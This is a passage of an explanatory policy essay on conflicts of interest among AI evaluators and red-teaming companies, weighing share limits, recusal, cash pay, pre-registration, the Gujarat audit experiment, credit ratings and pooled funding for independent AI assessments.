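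In 2005 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) limited its staff's shareholdings. Senior employees had to sell any shares above $15,000 in a single organisation that the NIH's work substantially affected, such as a drug company, while others had to report their holdings, according to *The challenge for NIH ethics policies*. The NIH also restricted consulting for industry as part of the same package, after more than a year of investigations had turned up potential conflicts of interest, according to MDedge's *NIH Tightens Ethics Rules for All Employees*.

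After the change, the share of NIH faculty who reported a relationship with industry fell from 52% to 33%, and the share who consulted for companies fell from 33% to 8%. Faculty published as much as before, about 5.3 papers a year each. The new rules on consulting probably explain most of the fall in consulting, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of the limit on stock holdings. They also don't show whether the research became less biased.

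The NIH published an evaluation of how the rules affected recruitment and retention. Of the faculty who answered a survey, 80% thought the rules were too restrictive and 77% thought they hindered the NIH's mission, but 45% thought they had improved public trust. The respondents had to obey the rules themselves, and a survey of staff leaves out scientists who turned down a job. An AI evaluator might find recruitment harder than the NIH did, because it competes with developers that offer valuable shares.

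A $15,000 limit would also affect almost every founder. In a company worth $300 million, it would allow her to keep 0.005%.

### Why a blind trust doesn't help a founder

Politicians sometimes put their investments into a blind trust, where a trustee takes control and buys and sells without telling them. After a while, they no longer know which companies they have a stake in, so they can't favour those companies.

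A blind trust doesn't work for a founder whose wealth is in one private company. She knows what she put into the trust, the trustee will struggle to sell it, and she would probably hear of any large sale because she works at the company. Until the trustee sells, her incentives don't change. A trust could help if the trustee had to sell by a fixed date and invest the money elsewhere, but that is a slow divestment. The trustee could also take over her shareholder votes. That might stop her from using them to block an awkward report, but a founder who also runs the company may not need votes to block it.

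### Stepping out of a decision

Recusal lets a researcher keep her shares. It works best when the decision has clear limits and other people can make it without her. For example, a professor who owns part of a red-teaming company could decline a seat on the working group that chooses which tests a state will recognise, but answer the group's questions in writing. The group would still have her knowledge, and anyone could later read what she had recommended.

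Recusal is harder to apply to research. If a founder writes eight of her 13 papers a year on attacks that her company defends against, recusing herself from every study related to its market would end most of her work. A narrower rule would let her design the attacks while a colleague without shares decides what counts as a success and writes the conclusions. This requires a second expert, preferably from another institution, since a junior colleague may not feel free to contradict her.

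*Frontier AI Auditing* similarly suggests that people who recently worked at a developer could do a specific technical job as subcontractors while someone else leads the audit. The paper acknowledges that the lead auditor might then become a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. It suggests requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

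The main argument for recusal is that someone who is absent from a decision can't vote on it. But she may still have chosen the question, trained the people who do vote, or spoken to them the day before. Recusal therefore does little to limit a founder's wider influence on which dangers her field takes seriously.

### Cash pay and delayed job moves

Some employees who help decide whether a developer's new model is safe to release are paid partly in shares, so they may lose money if they recommend a delay. Some people in AI safety therefore want developers to pay these employees entirely in cash. If a developer had 50 such employees and gave each $600,000 a year in shares, replacing the shares with cash would cost $30 million a year, which a company that raises billions could afford.

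The best objection is that shares can make a warning more convincing. An employee who calls for a delay at great cost to herself is probably sincere, and colleagues may listen more readily to a fellow shareholder than to someone on a separate pay scheme. But those shares also make her less likely to give the warning. A well-run company would act on the evidence of danger, regardless of what the warning cost the employee.

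An outside evaluator could also pay its testers only in cash. A tester with no options would have no direct financial reason to worry about the company's value, though she might still fear for her job if a large client left. Sales bonuses would again give her a financial stake in the company's success. A young company may not be able to afford cash-only pay, and the founders would still own their shares. The evidence that cash-only pay would help is weak. In the small experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, a fixed fee did not make advisers significantly less biased.

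Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest that come from job prospects rather than shareholdings. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends them both for developers' staff who become auditors and for auditors who go to work for developers. A wait before an audit gives old loyalties time to fade, and a wait afterwards makes it harder for a developer to quickly reward a friendly auditor with a job.

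Neither removes the incentive entirely. In the earlier example, a tester stood to gain an extra $1.2 million over four years by moving to a developer, and a 12-month wait would only delay that gain. A five-year ban would weaken the incentive much more, but it would also discourage skilled people from becoming testers.

A former employee may also still own shares in her old employer after the cooling-off period ends. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that people who leave AI developers usually can't sell their shares for some time. A rule on cooling-off periods therefore needs a separate rule on shares.

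### Fixing the test in advance and repeating it

A researcher who keeps her shares can give up some of her freedom in how she presents her results. If each attempt to hijack an AI agent has a 3% chance of success, and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries and a 95% chance in 100. Without that limit, the researcher could choose to stress any of these figures.

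Pre-registration means publishing the question, the measurements and the standard for success before seeing any results. If a researcher registers 100 attempts at an attack and explains why a real attacker could make that many, readers know that she didn't choose that number because it gave a frightening result. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends pre-registration for this reason, but also defends loosely planned red-teaming, which is how testers discover failures that nobody expected. A team could do both by exploring freely until it finds a new attack, then registering a test of that attack on models it hasn't tested.

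Pre-registration doesn't affect which dangers a researcher chooses to study. She could register ten excellent tests of the danger her company sells protection against and no tests of any other.

She could also promise to publish whatever she finds. This would help most with reassuring results, which a founder has little commercial reason to release. Outsiders can check whether she keeps this promise only if they know which tests have begun. If a public registry lists 12 tests and the company has published nine results, readers can ask about the other three. For work inside a developer, the contract would have to guarantee publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the developer publish a summary, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair, and that the developer's board get the full report. Some clients would refuse such terms.

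Replication tests whether a result is right. A rival evaluator has the skills to repeat a test and a good reason to expose a competitor's mistakes. But two companies that sell protection against prompt injection both gain when businesses fear it. A rival may show that one attack works less often than its discoverer reported, yet be happy not to challenge the wider fear of prompt injection.

A public body is a better check on warnings from companies that sell defences, because it doesn't sell them itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. With those resources, it could repeat some important tests. However, governments may have their own reasons to exaggerate or downplay dangers, and a public body also needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

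Repeat tests by the original firm are less useful against bias. Desai welcomed a new service that combines an established security audit with a certificate for AI agents and repeats the technical tests every quarter. Repeating the tests may show that an agent has become less safe, but the same testers could make the same generous judgements each time.

Repeating a random sample of tests, without telling evaluators in advance which ones, gives them a reason to be careful with all of them and costs less than repeating every test. Researchers have tried this with auditors in India, together with changes to who chose and paid them.

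### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment conducted with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat had required yearly audits of highly polluting factories. For most of these plants, a private firm visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

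Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, under rules that looked strict. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. The researchers concluded that auditors were often not taking all the measurements.

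The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors. In the first year the fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
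- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would happen.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

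The other plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. Auditors had apparently made up many readings just under the limit, low enough to be legal but not low enough to raise suspicion.

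| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings at 75% to 100% of the limit, auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75% to 100% of the limit, back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in auditors' reports compared with back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, though some auditors still made readings look better than they were. Several firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from better firms joining it.

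About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, most of which was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

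The regulator's habits explain this pattern. It issued a closure warning or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour mainly where the plant expected a serious penalty. The average fall depended partly on a few extremely dirty plants. It shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

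Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. The estimate depends on uncertain figures for the harm done by pollution, and it counts only part of what plants spent on cleaning up.

#### Why no single part can take the credit

Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, and later the accuracy bonus. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked, but not how well any part would work alone. The researchers judged their sample too small to test the parts separately. Testing every combination of the four changes would have required 16 groups of only about 30 plants each.

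The parts probably also depend on one another. Auditors might just keep a higher fee as profit if nothing else changed. With back-checks alone, clients would still be drawn to an auditor known for leniency. Random assignment without a proper fee would leave auditors unable to afford the measurements.

There is some evidence about individual parts. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend, while reports from the other plants barely changed. This suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so a simultaneous change could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that a recent back-check made firms more accurate at plants still under the old system, perhaps because auditors realised checks could happen there too.

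#### What carries over to AI

The audit firms in the experiment reported far more honestly, even though they remained private businesses and no one had to give up shares. If the main worry about AI evaluators is leniency towards developers, changing who chooses, pays and checks them may do more good than stopping researchers from owning shares in them.

The results are much less informative about exaggeration. The founder of an AI evaluation company might be able to create more work for the evaluation industry by frightening the public, but a Gujarat auditor couldn't do the same for auditing because the law already required the audits.

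Pollution is also easier to check than many AI risks. A second tester could rerun the same jailbreaks on the same version of a model within two weeks, much as the colleges repeated the pollution readings. But a back-check cannot establish in that time whether an evaluator was right to estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe.

### Accounting reform and credit ratings

After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed a milder reform than Gujarat's. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put auditors of public companies under a private nonprofit overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides who may audit these companies, and it investigates and fines auditors. The act also restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audited.

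Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress left that requirement out of the act. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar overseer for AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. An overseer that inspected auditors' files could discover that a tester had softened a finding, which the public would rarely learn. But it would need inspectors who understood the tests as well as the auditors did, and it would have little say over a founder's speeches or advice to legislators.

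Accounting rules also limit the share of a firm's annual fees that can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports the principle for AI but doubts these limits would be practical, because there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator that worked only for them would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%.

Even that limit might not be enough. If the client in the earlier example supplied 15% of the evaluator's revenue, a harsh report would still cost the founder an expected $0.36 million, three times her expected gain from the law.

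Credit ratings offer evidence on what happens when someone other than the client pays. Strobl and Xia, whose work Duflo and colleagues cite, compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, while the other charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. A simple difference in methods would not explain this pattern, though the companies that brought in more business may have differed in other ways.

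Duflo and colleagues also cite research by Griffin and Tang on one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business of issuing them, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. For this reason, an evaluator with a sales team could give the final decision on a report to people who don't deal with clients.

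In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the credit rating agencies to charge for ratings upfront. This would make it harder for borrowers to collect several opinions and pay only for the most favorable. Upfront payment could similarly stop an AI developer from withholding a fee after a bad report, but the developer could still choose a more lenient evaluator next time.

Insurers or businesses that use a model could also pay for its evaluation, as an AI equivalent of investor payment. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that insurers deserve particular attention because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But insurers aren't neutral, since a frightening report could help them justify a higher premium.

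### Pooled money and assigned evaluators

Two proposals would stop AI developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US federal body that would accredit evaluators and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would fund the system through fees. They could not pick a lenient evaluator, and evaluators would have less to gain from being known as lenient.

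A developer that expects a bad report can stay out of an opt-in system. The system would work better if customers, insurers or regulators refused to rely on audits from outside the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would also need protection from political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so a developer with allies in government might hope for a favorable evaluator.

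Random assignment would reduce that danger, as in Gujarat, but AI evaluators are less interchangeable than pollution auditors. Apollo Research specialises in deception by models and SecureBio in biological risks, and *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the field has only a few hundred full-time staff. If only two organisations can do a particular test, the developer will have a good idea of who its evaluator will be even under random assignment.

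Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in July 2025. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was then $19 billion to $100 billion a year. The contribution would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per developer. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and move them to a different developer after a set period. Evaluators would also have a protected way to report interference.

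Koivula and Tlaie chose a German precedent. After a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into today's TÜV inspection companies. Boiler owners had a strong reason to want honest inspections, because an explosion would destroy their own property. An AI developer may bear only a small part of the harm its model does, so it has less reason to pay for strict evaluators.

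Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, to bring the fund's founding members together and provide the first money. No single developer could punish an evaluator by cancelling its contract. But if the fund were voluntary, its largest contributors could threaten together to leave, which would be harder under a compulsory levy.

*Frontier AI Auditing* considers funding audits through regulator-run pools, industry-wide levies, insurers or business customers, but recommends none of these because there is so little evidence about how well they work. The paper calls for progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. The Center for Democracy and Technology's survey of current proposals includes another option, a government body that tests AI systems itself and approves them before release. Such a body would have no shareholders, but it would have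 to compete with developers for staff.

Pooled payment would greatly weaken the incentive to please a client, but not the gain from greater demand for testing. The founder in the earlier example was choosing between a harsh report on her largest client and a general warning about all models. If a fund paid her company and kept assigning it work whatever it reported, she would no longer risk losing the client:

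| Expected effect on the founder's stake | Developer chooses and pays | Fund assigns and pays |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh report on the client | Loss of $0.60 million | Gain of $0.12 million |
| Warning about all models | Gain of $0.168 million | Gain of $0.24 million |

She could now publish the harsh report without losing money, which is a large improvement. But she would gain more from the warning than before, and no client could punish her for exaggerating it. A fund might therefore make evaluators more honest about individual developers but give their owners more reason to overstate the danger of AI in general.

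A fixed budget would limit this effect. If contributions stayed at 0.05% of capital spending however frightened people became, a warning would not enlarge the fund. But legislators could still raise the percentage, and an evaluator could sell tests and filters to thousands of businesses outside the fund. The fund could refuse to hire companies with such products, but it would then lose some of the best attackers. It could also pay for random back-checks, which would catch exaggerated test results but not exaggeration in an interview or in advice on a bill. Divestment and recusal address that kind of influence more directly.
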